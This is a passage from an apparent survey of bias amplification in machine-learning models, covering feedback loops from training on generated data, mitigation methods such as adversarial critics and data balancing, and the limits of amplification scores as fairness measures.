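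Some of the counts also seem to be very small. Every rate for Asian patients is a whole multiple of 4.76 per 10,000 words, the rate that one occurrence in 2,100 words would give. The rates for "agreed" were 5.38 for Black patients and 5.17 for white patients, so a handful of words could reverse the difference. The audit shows that stating a patient's race and gender affects ClinicalBERT's predictions, but it is weak evidence about where the bias comes from.

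### When training on model output is stable

Generated text and images can end up in the training data of later models. If each model adds a little bias, the additions might accumulate. Taori and Hashimoto worked out when this accumulation has a limit.

In their set-up, a model first trains on examples that people have labelled. Each round then adds *m* new examples with human labels and *k* with labels from the latest model, and a new model trains on everything collected so far. Suppose that each model's labels exceed the bias of its training data by δ. If the dataset settles at an excess bias of *e*, the new human labels have no excess and the new model labels have an excess of e + δ. With *h* as the human share of new examples, m / (m + k), the dataset stays where it is when

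e = (1 − h)(e + δ)

Solving this gives e = (1 − h)δ / h, so the model's own excess is

e + δ = δ / h = δ (m + k) / m

Taori and Hashimoto proved that the excess never goes above this limit if the training method's error is at most δ, however large the dataset grows. The limit is five times δ if models supply 80% of the new labels and twice δ if they supply half. There is no limit if humans supply none of the new labels.

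The researchers tested this on small colour images generated by a diffusion model, half of which showed dogs. The dataset grew from 50,000 images to 500,000 over 90 rounds. The share of images that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when models supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when they supplied half. The networks passed on very little bias because they classified the animals accurately and roughly preserved the proportions in their training data.

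imSitu was less stable, because the first model had already raised the share of women from 70% to 90% in activities associated with women. With an error of 20 points, the theoretical limit is beyond 100% in both conditions and so offers no protection. After 16 rounds, the share of women was 97% with mostly model labels and 95% with half. Activities associated with men drifted the other way. Most of the increase, 20 of the 27 points, came from the first model, before any feedback.

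A third experiment used GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences over 13 rounds, with 80% of the new text coming from the model. The average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling. With beam search, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the researchers' estimated limit. A loop can also make a trait rarer. About 23% of the human text was toxic, but toxicity in the beam-search output started at 14.5% and fell to 11.5%.

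### Language models trained on their own biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested a similar loop for gender and occupation. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies split equally among 28 professions. The model then generated new biographies for the next round of training. In one version, it continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography, so about half of the text was new. In the other, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three examples.

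After each round, the model read real biographies and chose between the person's profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. The researchers measured the gap between its accuracy for men and for women in each profession, then took the root mean square of the 28 gaps. In the table, "same model" means that training continued from the previous round, and "restarted" means that each round began from an earlier version of the model.

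| Further rounds | Human text only | Same model, continuations | Same model, whole biographies | Restarted, continuations | Restarted, whole biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

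The gap grew in all four versions with generated text but not with human text, which is good evidence that the generated biographies caused the increase. In some professions, the gap changed much more than the average. With the same model and continuations, the advantage for women among nurses grew from 9 points to 43, and the advantage for men among attorneys grew from 21 to 49. In other professions, the gap rose and fell between rounds. The study gives no margins of error, so small differences between the columns may be random.

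Proskurina and colleagues call this "fairness collapse" and argue that it appears before other signs of decline. The first round supports their claim, since the gap rose by 2.7 points with continuations while the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, barely moved. But by the fourth round, the MMLU score had fallen from 42.1% to 33.8%. It also fell to 34.6% with human text, so most of the decline came from repeated training on a small dataset. The researchers also report that the model became better at predicting text, but they measured this on the text it had just trained on, which may have been more predictable.

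A gap can shrink because a model makes more ordinary mistakes, which can hide a bias, as they do in the count-based scores for classifiers. For the model that wrote whole biographies, the gap returned almost to its starting value, but accuracy at choosing professions fell from 80% to 72%, and the MMLU score fell to 24.6%, about what guessing would give.

These figures describe unequal accuracy, not the association between gender and profession in the model's output. The study did not report whether the generated biographies had more female nurses than the human ones. In the continuations, the opening words would often have already established the person's gender, so the change may come from how the model described women and men.

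### Replacing photographs with generated images

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, found no such consistent increase with images. They replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the images in two datasets, CC3M and COCO, with pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from the original captions. They trained a version of CLIP on 2.8 million images from CC3M and two captioning models on COCO.

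The comparisons for the CLIP model covered groups by gender, age, ethnicity and skin tone. On CC3M, as the share of generated images grew, the model's ability to find the right picture for a caption became more equal between women and men but less equal between age groups. About half of the comparisons had no clear trend. The captioning results, measured by LIC, were also mixed.

| Generated images | Gender, ClipCap | Gender, Transformer | Skin tone, ClipCap | Skin tone, Transformer |
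|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 5.1 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 3.9 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| All | 3.5 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

Only the skin-tone score for ClipCap was clearly higher at the end than at the start. Most of the other scores changed by no more than three or four points, which is how much the human baseline moved when Nair and colleagues changed only how they replaced missing words.

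Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mixed results. First, the original datasets may already have been about as biased as Stable Diffusion's pictures. COCO's validation images, for example, include 9,873 of people with lighter skin and 1,096 of people with darker skin. Second, Stable Diffusion often blurred faces, which could have kept the models from learning to recognise gender or age, a protection that better image generators would remove.

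The experiment's design also made a large increase in bias less likely. It covered a single round of replacement, so bias could not build up from one model to the next, and all the captions were still written by people. Using those captions as prompts resembles the condition in which Seshadri and colleagues found almost no amplification. Chen and colleagues assumed that people write prompts the way they write captions. If people who post generated pictures online use shorter prompts that don't mention gender, those pictures will be more skewed than the ones in this experiment.

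## Training methods that reduce amplification

Different causes of amplification need different remedies. If a model exaggerates a majority because it has to give a single answer, adjusting its answers may be enough. If it has learned to use gender as evidence, developers have to change what it learns. Few studies compare these remedies on the same measure, and several report accuracy or overall bias instead of amplification.

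### Constraining the predictions

Zhao and colleagues published a remedy together with their measure. Their algorithm leaves the trained model alone and changes its answers, so that the gender split for each label stays close to the split in the training data. If b* is men's share of the people with a label in the training data, the predictions should satisfy

b* − 0.05 ≤ men / (men + women) ≤ b* + 0.05

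These limits apply to the whole set of test images, so the algorithm can't choose the answer for each photograph independently. Trying every combination of answers would take far too long. The researchers used Lagrangian relaxation, a standard technique that replaces each limit with an adjustable penalty λ:

1. Every penalty starts at zero.
2. For each photograph, the model picks the answer with the highest score after penalties.
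3. The algorithm counts the men and women with each label and updates each penalty: λ becomes λ + 0.1 × violation, or zero if that is negative.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until every share is within its limits, or for 100 rounds.

In imSitu, men were 33% of the people cooking in the training data but 16% in the predictions. The lower limit on men's share of the predictions is 28%, so the violation is 0.28 × women − 0.72 × men. If the model labels 84 women and 16 men as cooking, the violation is 12 and the penalty becomes 1.2. In the next round, the score for "woman cooking" falls by 0.28 × 1.2 and the score for "man cooking" rises by 0.72 × 1.2. This shifts the difference between the two scores by 1.2 in every photograph, so the prediction changes only where "woman cooking" was ahead by less than 1.2.

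On the test sets, the algorithm reduced amplification by 40.5% for imSitu (from 0.042 to 0.025) and by 47.5% for COCO (from 0.040 to 0.021). Accuracy fell by only 0.13 and 0.02 percentage points. But 102 of the 212 verbs and 16 of the 66 objects remained outside their limits, and men's share of the people cooking rose only to 20%. The algorithm was also less effective for labels with little bias in the training data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the bias there comes from the images, so a penalty that doesn't depend on their contents can't correct it. On COCO, changing the threshold for predicting "man" worked better.

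The algorithm did not reduce amplification in a later test by Wang and colleagues, who measured how much a model's predictions reveal about gender. On COCO, the original type of model had a leakage amplification of 12.85 points without the algorithm and 13.15 with it, while F1 fell from 52.5 to 51.3. This is probably because the algorithm can stay within its limits by changing the predicted gender without changing the predicted objects. An attacker that infers people's real gender from those objects would then be as accurate as before.

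The method works only for a model that predicts the attribute, and it needs a large batch of new images with roughly the same gender split as the training data.

### Training against a critic

Adversarial training tries to stop the network from using gender at all. Wang and colleagues trained a second model, called a critic, alongside the network. The critic guesses a person's gender from the numbers in one of the network's hidden layers, and its training makes those guesses as accurate as possible. The network's training minimises

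network loss = label loss − λ × critic loss

Both losses are cross-entropy. Because of the minus sign, the network's loss falls when the critic does worse, so training removes gender information from the hidden layer. The weight λ, which is unrelated to the penalties above, sets how much label accuracy to sacrifice to remove that information.

Suppose the critic assigns the correct gender a probability of 90%, for a loss of 0.11. With no information about gender, it could do no better than 50%, for a loss of 0.69. The difference is 0.58, so if λ is 1, removing the gender cues lowers the network's total loss as long as the label loss rises by less than 0.58. If λ is 0.1, the label loss must rise by less than 0.058.

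The researchers first trained the network's classification layers, then the critic, and then both models together. Each batch for the critic had equal numbers of men and women. They tried the critic at two hidden layers. In a third version, another network learned to hide parts of the photograph itself, and the critic predicted gender from what was left.

They compared these methods with covering people up.

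| Method | COCO amplification | COCO F1 | imSitu amplification | imSitu F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 9.93 | 53.75 | 20.47 | 40.11 |
| Black out faces | 9.29 | 51.81 | 19.78 | 37.29 |
| Blur people | 8.20 | 50.26 | – | – |
| Black out people's outlines | 5.96 | 48.72 | – | – |
| Black out a box around people | 5.29 | 41.81 | 10.08 | 22.75 |
| Critic on a masked photograph | 8.02 | 52.82 | 15.49 | 36.88 |
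| Critic at an earlier hidden layer | 6.54 | 51.08 | 16.24 | 38.35 |
| Critic at a later hidden layer | 4.57 | 52.54 | 6.63 | 37.85 |
| Balanced data, no critic | 10.37 | 42.89 | 21.63 | 33.94 |
| Balanced data, critic at the later layer | 2.51 | 38.98 | 4.64 | 30.37 |

The critic at the later layer cut amplification by more than half on COCO and by two thirds on imSitu, while lowering F1 by 1.2 and 2.3 points, respectively. Covering people with boxes reduced amplification less. It also lowered F1 by 12 and 17 points, because a box also hides the objects people hold. For comparison, the researchers added random noise to the network's features, which reduces leakage but lowers accuracy. Only adversarial training consistently gave a better trade-off between leakage and accuracy than noise did.

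Leakage fell by 5.5 points on COCO and 14.3 on imSitu. F1 barely changed, so the disputed correction for random errors was nearly the same before and after, and the reduction doesn't depend on it. However, the attackers used continuous scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much the gap between women and men in the final labels shrank.

Combining the critic with balanced data gave the lowest amplification. In unbalanced data, even perfect predictions reveal something about gender, so a model would have to make mistakes to remove all gender information. Balancing largely eliminates this conflict. But the combination lowered F1 by 15 points on COCO and 10 on imSitu compared with the original network, mostly because balancing discarded so many photographs.

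### Can a later attacker recover the attribute?

Even when a critic does no better than chance, another model might still find gender information. Wang and colleagues tested whether the predictions still revealed gender by training new attackers to guess it from the finished networks' predictions. With the critic at the later layer, these attackers were correct 64.9% of the time on COCO, down from 70.5%, and 62.7% on imSitu, down from 76.9%.

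Later attackers can still recover some gender information. Part of it comes from the labels, since attackers could predict gender with accuracies of 60.4% and 56.0% from true labels with a similar number of random errors. The later attackers used only the predictions, not the hidden layer. Developers who want to reuse that layer for another task would have to test it separately, preferably with several kinds of attacker.

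### Reweighting and subsampling

Balancing directly addresses the association in the data. It left leakage in COCO and imSitu, but it can work well when there is one known misleading attribute. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested it on four such tasks. In one, a network had to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, where blond men were rare. The others involved birds on misleading backgrounds, pairs of sentences with negation words, and toxic comments that mention identity groups.

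Subsampling discards examples until every combination of label and attribute has as few as the rarest one. Reweighting keeps all the examples but draws the rare combinations more often during training. In a dataset of 162,770 celebrity photographs, only 1,387 showed blond men, so subsampling kept just 5,548, about 3%. Even so, accuracy for the worst combination rose from 79.7% to 85.6% with subsampling, compared with 84.3% with reweighting.

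The researchers also tested two more complicated methods. Group DRO gives more weight to whichever combination currently has the highest loss. Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, then trains another with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong, on the assumption that the misleading cue fails in those cases. The table gives averages over the four tasks. The last two columns show how many points each method loses with weak regularisation (little weight decay and no early stopping), and when developers choose its settings by average accuracy instead of accuracy for the worst combination.

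| Method | Attribute labels in training | Accuracy, worst combination | Loss, weak regularisation | Loss, settings chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 73.5% | 9.4 | 15.6 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1% | 9.9 | 19.7 |
| Reweight labels only | No | 76.2% | 6.5 | 13.1 |
| Subsample labels only | No | 69.6% | 8.5 | 24.4 |
| Reweight labels and attributes | Yes | 78.4% | 12 | 17.2 |
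| Subsample labels and attributes | Yes | 78.8% | 1.5 | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 10.3 | 14.9 |

Simple balancing nearly matched Group DRO, which did better mostly on the sentence task. Reweighting depends on regularisation because a large network can fit every training example exactly, whatever the weights. In linear models that separate the labels perfectly, training without regularisation provably gives the same boundary for any positive weights. Subsampling removes examples, so it can move the boundary without regularisation.

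These results measure only accuracy, which a method can improve without reducing amplification. Subsampling can also discard rare cases that a model needs. Wilson, Millard and colleagues found balanced subsets useful against a known bias in coloured digits, but they warn that aggressive pruning may itself amplify bias (*Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*, 2026).

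### Balancing images with captions

Web images come with free text, so there is no fixed list of labels to balance. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, detected gender and occupation in both the images and the captions, then chose the probability *q* of keeping each pair. Write s = 1 if a pair involves a man and 0 otherwise, y = 1 if it involves a given occupation, and π for the desired share of men. The probabilities have to satisfy two conditions, within a small tolerance:

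average of q (s − π) = 0

average of q (s − π) y = 0

The first condition gives the dataset the desired share of men, and the second does the same within the occupation. If a dataset contains 80 male and 20 female pilots, keeping a quarter of the men and all the women gives 20 of each. The algorithm changes the probabilities as little as possible, and in the experiments it removed about 10% of the pairs.

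The researchers also worried about confounding. Even after balancing, a model might link pilots with men because cockpits resemble machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. They therefore used a language model to generate proxies such as "computer" and "briefcase", and made a second version of the dataset in which gender was also unrelated to these proxies.

Researchers trained more than 150 versions of CLIP. Balancing the training data reduced the models' general preference for "man" over "woman" in images with no evidence of gender, and it also reduced the link between gender and occupation. Adding proxy variables reduced the general preference further, especially in models with large representations and long training, but made balancing less effective at reducing the link with occupation. The researchers suspect that the balancing algorithm couldn't satisfy all the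 extra conditions at once.

In a larger experiment, they trained SigLIP, a CLIP-like model, on ten billion examples and balanced the proxies too. They then showed it photographs of a man and a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. For the most biased occupation, the gap between how often it chose the man and the woman fell from 38.8 to 29.9 points on one set of faces, from 38.2 to 33.7 on another, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on more varied photographs.

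The timing of balancing also mattered. A model's general preference depended on the last data it saw, even if that data made up only 10% of its training. The link with occupations changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, so the researchers recommend balancing from the start.

Balancing didn't significantly affect the models' ability to recognise gender, unlike adversarial training, which aims to remove information about gender. Balancing improved image classification but made the models worse at matching images with captions, because it removed many pictures of people. With SigLIP and better-filtered data, it slightly improved both. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but isn't sufficient for fair behaviour. They didn't compare the models' bias with the bias in the data, so these reductions don't show whether the models amplified the data's bias.

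### Writing the missing examples

Balancing does little for a group with almost no examples. In the science tests studied in *BRIDGE the Gap*, top-scoring answers by English learners made up less than 1% of all answers. Ordinary training minimises average error, so a group with 1% of the examples contributes about 1% of the training signal. The model then learns what a top answer looks like mainly from fluent speakers.

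The remedy, called BRIDGE, uses GPT-4o to combine the scientific content of a fluent speaker's top answer with the language patterns of an English learner's answer. A second model discards results that don't look like real student writing. The test covered five questions, with about 1,400 training answers for each and 20 extra top answers in the style of English learners. It compared BRIDGE with repeating existing answers, paraphrasing them and adding real ones. The figures are amplification in percentage points, averaged over ten training runs.

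| Extra answers | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 1.32 | 0.73 | 1.56 | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| Repeated | 1.07 | 1.21 | 0.36 | 2.00 | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| Paraphrased | 0.82 | 1.32 | 0.75 | 2.23 | 1.42 | 1.31 |
| Real | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 1.70 | 1.31 | 0.90 |
| BRIDGE | −0.14 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 1.70 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

BRIDGE reduced average amplification by 44% and changed scoring accuracy by no more than about 0.2 points. The study reports statistically significant reductions for questions with larger initial amplification, such as 1 and 5, but amplification rose slightly on question 4. Results also varied between runs by about as much as the typical improvement, so the finding that BRIDGE did better than real answers is tentative.

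The method also assumes that content and language can be separated, which is reasonable for short science answers but not for essays scored partly on language quality.

### Several attributes at once

Suppressing one misleading cue can make a model rely more on another. *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, 2025) addresses this with a method that handles several known cues together. Its main tests reverse the usual roles of gender and other attributes. The model predicts gender, and the misleading cues are lipstick and heavy make-up in celebrity photographs, or sports and kitchen objects in COCO.

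In the first stage, a separate network learns to recognise each cue, and the main model trains on its own features with the cue features added. The second stage removes the extra features and trains the main model further with the penalty

penalty = Σ_j (g · d_j)²

Here *g* is the gradient, which shows how the error would change if the model's features changed slightly, and *d_j* is the direction in which cue *j* changes those features. A low penalty means small changes in the lipstick cue, for instance, have little effect on the error.

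The researchers' score measured how much predicted associations differed from the true ones in the same test images, regardless of direction, so it also counted weakened associations. On COCO, the score fell from 0.84 with ordinary training to 0.10, and accuracy for people shown with sports objects atypical of their gender rose from 64.6% to 83.9%. On the celebrity photographs, the score fell only from 0.37 to 0.35, probably because make-up is so closely tied to gender in that dataset.

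On artificial digits, the older score for combinations of labels gave different results. It rose from 14.3 to 16.7 when the misleading colours matched the digit in 90% of training images, fell from 14.4 to 12.4 at 95%, and rose from 14.5 to 26.7 at 99%. Yet accuracy at 99% improved from 25.5% to 74.6%. The older score compares predictions with the training data, but the test digits had a different distribution of colours. To label them correctly, a model has to depart from the associations in its training data, and the score penalises this.

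### Size, regularisation and stopping time

Developers can also choose a model's size, regularisation and training time with bias in mind. In Hall and colleagues' experiments, amplification was lowest in models of intermediate size, and at a stronger weight decay than the one that gave the highest accuracy. These choices may reduce amplification with little extra effort, but researchers have not found settings that work everywhere. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, the best weight decay for ordinary training ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1, depending on the task.

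Their results also suggest that how developers choose settings matters more than balancing the data. With ordinary training, choosing settings by accuracy on the worst combination of label and attribute, instead of by average accuracy, added 15.6 points. Subsampling by label and attribute added another 5.3. Reweighting and Group DRO reached their best results early and then declined with further training, while this subsampling was more stable.

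Random variation makes tuning a model to reduce amplification harder than tuning it for accuracy. Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of network five times each to recognise two facial traits. The networks ranked consistently by accuracy, but their amplification varied too much between runs to rank them. Developers who compare settings on a single run could therefore choose one whose low amplification was due to chance. The ratio of common to rare combinations in the training data, however, clearly affected amplification.

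### When one direction improves and the other worsens

A method can reduce amplification in one direction and increase it in the other. In 2018, Hendricks and colleagues designed the Equalizer, a captioning model, to improve the gender words in captions. Wang and Russakovsky compared some of its captions with those of a standard model. For one photograph, the standard model described a man at a market selling bananas. The Equalizer correctly described a woman, but with a red dress and an umbrella. For another, the standard model described a man on a motorcycle with a dog, while the Equalizer described a woman on a bench next to a dog.

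In these examples, the scene has less influence on the predicted gender, so label-to-attribute amplification falls. But the predicted gender has more influence on the rest of the caption, which increases attribute-to-label amplification, possibly because the model writes captions word by word and a firm choice of "woman" makes it more likely to use words associated with women later. Wang and Russakovsky selected these captions as illustrations and didn't measure how often the problem occurs.

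Covering people in COCO photographs had the opposite effect. Replacing "man" and "woman" with "person" in every caption would eliminate label-to-attribute amplification, but the model could still describe women and men in stereotyped scenes. Developers therefore need to measure amplification in both directions unless the model doesn't predict the attribute.

### Attribute labels and unlabelled confounders

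Most of these methods need attribute labels, and few can deal with a confounder that nobody has labelled.

| Method | Attribute labels needed | Effect on an unlabelled confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint algorithm | In training | None on the model's use of it |
| Critic | In training | Can remove it if it reveals the attribute |
| Covering people | None, but needs people's locations | Removes only cues in the covered area |
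| Reweighting or subsampling by label and attribute | In training and for choosing settings | No direct effect |
| Balancing with proxies | In training, with labels for the proxies | Covers only proxies that someone has named |
| BRIDGE | In training | Not tested |
| Method for several attributes | In training, for every known cue | No direct effect |
| Just Train Twice | Only for choosing settings | Can reduce reliance on it if early mistakes reveal it |

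A critic can act on a confounder that has not been identified. In the invented cooking dataset, a child appeared with 60% of the women and 25% of the men. A critic that detected the child could predict gender correctly 67.5% of the time, so training would tend to remove information about the child. But the child's presence alone also predicted cooking correctly for 67.5% of the photographs. Removing this information would reduce accuracy unless the network could recognise cooking in other ways.

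Just Train Twice is the only method in the table that searches for misleading cues without using attribute labels during training, but it beat ordinary training by an average of just 0.6 points. Its results also depended heavily on using attribute labels to choose the settings. Hirota and colleagues' method of replacing the people in photographs with synthetic women and men is more promising for confounders in the background, because nobody has to list them first.

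## What an amplification score says about fairness

A developer who has reduced a model's amplification to zero might conclude that the model is now fair. Using the score as a fairness test rests on three premises:

- The labels in the data are true.
- The association between label and attribute in the data is an acceptable target.
- A model's predictions should not show a stronger association than that target.

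Wang and Russakovsky acknowledge that their score assumes a known truth, and that it treats a perfectly accurate model as perfectly fair even if the data link a label to an attribute. If all three premises hold, a positive score is a sign of unfairness, but a score of zero doesn't prove fairness, because a model can be unfair in other ways.

### When the labels are wrong or missing

Labels are most dependable for things that anyone can check, such as whether a photograph shows a dog. Predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime is harder, because two people with the same recorded history may behave differently. The labels for this task typically come from arrest records, which reflect policing as well as crime.

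Suppose that two groups of 100 people each include 50 who reoffend, but police arrest 40 of the 50 in one group and 20 of the 50 in the other. A model that predicts new arrests for 40% of the first group and 20% of the second shows no amplification, although the 20-point gap doesn't exist in people's behaviour. A model that predicted 50% for both groups would match their behaviour, but against the arrest data it would appear to have removed a 20-point bias and to be less accurate.

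Other tasks have no true labels. Many words could fill the blank in "The [blank] went on a walk", so an evaluator has to decide what proportions would be right before measuring how far a model departs from them.

### When the data record past discrimination

Accurate labels can still record unfair decisions. Suppose 100 men and 100 women with equal qualifications applied to a company, which hired 40 of the men and 20 of the women. The labels correctly show who was hired. A model that recommends 40 men and 20 women has zero amplification, but a company that followed it would continue the discrimination.

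Wang and Russakovsky accept that one might call a model without amplification "necessarily unfair" in such a setting. They consider the score less suitable for decisions that allocate resources, and suggest using it instead for models that detect automated accounts on social media. Whether an account is automated is a matter of fact, and a detector could be biased against names from certain regions.

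Whether a hiring record counts as biased can depend on the measure. If 50 of 200 men and 25 of 100 women get jobs, the count-based directional score shows no bias, because the hiring rates are equal. DPA, the score Tokas and colleagues proposed, shows bias because the four combinations of gender and outcome aren't equally common, and it may therefore understate any amplification. Tokas and colleagues consider equal counts a better standard for a dataset of men and women photographed indoors and outdoors.

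### COMPAS and unequal errors

COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, showed almost no bias amplification, but it had very different false positive rates for two racial groups. A false positive here is a person whom the tool labels high-risk but who, according to the records, does not reoffend. Wang and Russakovsky expected so little amplification because the tool's designers had calibrated it within each group.

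An invented example shows how both results can be true.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Arrested again | 50 | 30 |
| Labelled high-risk | 50 | 30 |
| Labelled high-risk and arrested again | 35 | 21 |
| False positives | 15 | 9 |
| False positive rate | 15 / 50 = 30% | 9 / 70 = 13% |

The predicted rates match the recorded ones, so there is no amplification. In both groups, 70% of the people labelled high-risk are arrested again, so the label is also equally reliable. But among people who are not arrested again, those in group A are more than twice as likely to have been labelled high-risk.

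Write *p* for the share of a group who are arrested again and *v* for the share of high-risk labels that are correct. If the predicted and recorded rates match, then

false positive rate = p (1 − v) / (1 − p)

If *v* is the same in both groups and below 1, the group with the higher *p* must have the higher false positive rate. So when the groups' recorded rates differ, an imperfect tool can't match those rates, be equally reliable for both groups and have equal false positive rates all at once. Zero amplification doesn't show which of these properties matters most to defendants.

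### What the model adds

The best reply to these objections is that the score is meant only to isolate the model's own contribution. A developer who may not be responsible for a company's past hiring decisions is still responsible for a model that widens the gap from 20 points to 30.

Wang and Russakovsky add that avoiding amplification doesn't conflict with accuracy, since a perfectly accurate model scores zero. Demographic parity, which requires that groups receive positive predictions at the same rate, does conflict with accuracy if the recorded rates differ. In the example of the 40 men and 20 women, any model that satisfies parity must disagree with at least 20 of the 200 labels, so it can't be more than 90% accurate.

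This advantage is certain only for a perfect model. In the earlier example with weak evidence (m = 0.5), the most accurate classifier widened a 60-point gap to 88 points, and narrowing it would have reduced accuracy. Hall and colleagues likewise concluded that developers may sometimes have to trade accuracy against amplification when they choose a model's settings.

The premise that a model should never exceed the association in its data also needs support. Wang and Russakovsky argue that errors that continue a history of harm are worse than other errors, so labelling too many women as cooking is worse than labelling too many men. They suggest that patterns in the training data often show which errors are harmful. That works when the data follow the stereotype, but photographs of restaurant kitchens might mostly show men, and a model that exaggerated that pattern would weaken the stereotype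 that cooking is for women.

The average also gives every label equal weight. In the COCO experiment with people visible, label-to-attribute amplification was 9.5 percentage points for umbrellas and 7.9 for handbags. Whether either figure matters depends on what someone uses the model for.

### One language model, four baselines

An experiment with FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks, shows how much the result depends on the choice of target. Wang and Russakovsky used 20 sentence patterns such as "he is a new cook", combining "is" or "was" with ten common adjectives. They tested 32 occupations, hiding either the pronoun or the occupation, and used the model's probabilities instead of its top answers. They compared the same outputs with four baselines.

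| Baseline | Occupation's effect on the pronoun | Pronoun's effect on the occupation |
|---|---|---|
| "He" and "she" equally likely | 0.137 ± 0.023 | 0.008 ± 0.005 |
| "He", "she" and "they" equally likely | 0.091 ± 0.015 | 0.006 ± 0.004 |
| Counts from English Wikipedia | 0.037 ± 0.031 | 0.000 ± 0.004 |
| US labour statistics, 2016 | −0.125 ± 0.003 | −0.009 ± 0.005 |

The sign of an amplification score can depend on the baseline. If men hold 90% of the jobs in an occupation and the model gives "he" a probability of 70%, the score is +20 points against an even split and −20 points against the labour statistics.

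The baselines also have weaknesses. An even split has no direction of bias, so the researchers took each occupation's direction from WinoBias, an existing test of gender stereotypes. In Wikipedia, they counted any gendered word that appeared with an occupation, so "She went to see the doctor" would count toward female doctors. They present the figures as a demonstration, not a precise measurement of the training text.

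Adding "they" lowered both scores by a third. Dividing the same total by three pronouns instead of two would have exactly this effect, so the drop probably doesn't mean the model is less biased by this standard.

The right baseline depends on the question. The training text is the right baseline for checking whether training strengthened an association. Labour statistics would suit a program meant to describe the current workforce, while an even split might suit one that writes job advertisements.

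### Variation between training runs

Two models with the same design, data and accuracy can have different amplification scores. Training usually starts from random values and minimises an error measure used in place of accuracy, so separate runs can produce models that are equally accurate but differ in other ways. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect.

This is why Wang and Russakovsky couldn't rank three network designs by amplification in their experiment on facial traits in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The 95% confidence intervals for the difference in false positive rates also overlapped, so this difference couldn't show which design was fairer either.

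Wang and Russakovsky also checked how often researchers report this uncertainty. They took the first 25 search results on fairness from each of three major conferences and excluded those that were off-topic or had no suitable measurements. Of the 48 remaining papers, 25 gave at least one fairness result without error bars. The survey dates from 2021, so practice may have changed.

Variation between runs can also be useful. Tokas and colleagues suggest using amplification to choose among equally accurate models. A developer who does this should measure the chosen model again on new test data, because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to underestimate that model's amplification.

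### An evaluation procedure

These problems suggest the following steps for evaluating a model:

1. Name the baseline and explain why it suits the question. If the target is equality or the real world instead of the training data, say so.
2. Match the conditions. Compare predicted labels with true labels, not scores with labels, and compare generated images with training images whose captions resemble the prompts.
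3. Report both directions, unless the model doesn't predict the attribute, and report every pair of label and attribute. In the COCO experiment, average attribute-to-label amplification was only 0.1 percentage points, but it was 1.5 for hot dogs and −1.4 for sports balls. DPA can't provide this breakdown, so it needs a count-based score beside it.
4. Choose thresholds deliberately. Matching the overall share of positive predictions to the share in the data, as Wang and Russakovsky did for COCO, corrects a general excess but not a gap between groups. In the worked example with moderate evidence (m = 1), the overall share was already correct, and the gap still grew from 60 points to 68.
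5. Train the model several times and give confidence intervals. If retraining costs too much, resample the test set, although this captures only the uncertainty from the choice of test cases.
6. Look for unlabelled cues, especially in balanced data. When Tokas and colleagues gradually hid a person in a balanced set of COCO photographs, the network relied more on skis and ski poles, which were not among the labels, to guess the person's gender. Matched test sets and attackers that guess the attribute from predictions can reveal other cues.
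7. Report each group's prediction rates and error rates beside the amplification score, since COMPAS would pass a test of amplification alone.

### Fairness tests for language models

Common fairness tests for language models don't measure the same thing as an amplification score. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) divides these tests into two types. Some change only the person's identity in a sentence and check whether the model responds differently. WinoBias, for example, contrasts "The doctor asked the nurse to help her" with the same sentence ending in "him". Others give the model a question or the start of a sentence and check its response for stereotypes. BBQ does this with questions covering nine demographic categories, and some of the questions don't contain enough information to answer.

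Both types can reveal bias in a model's output, but neither compares that output with the training data. If a developer publishes only these results, outsiders can't tell whether the model amplified a bias or reproduced it unless they can examine the training data. The survey also warns that tests built from natural text may contain biases of their own, which makes it hard to tell whether a poor result comes from the model or the text.

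### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists some credit scoring and software that sorts job applications as examples. Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test these systems. The amended text, reproduced in *Article 10* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to examine the datasets for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.

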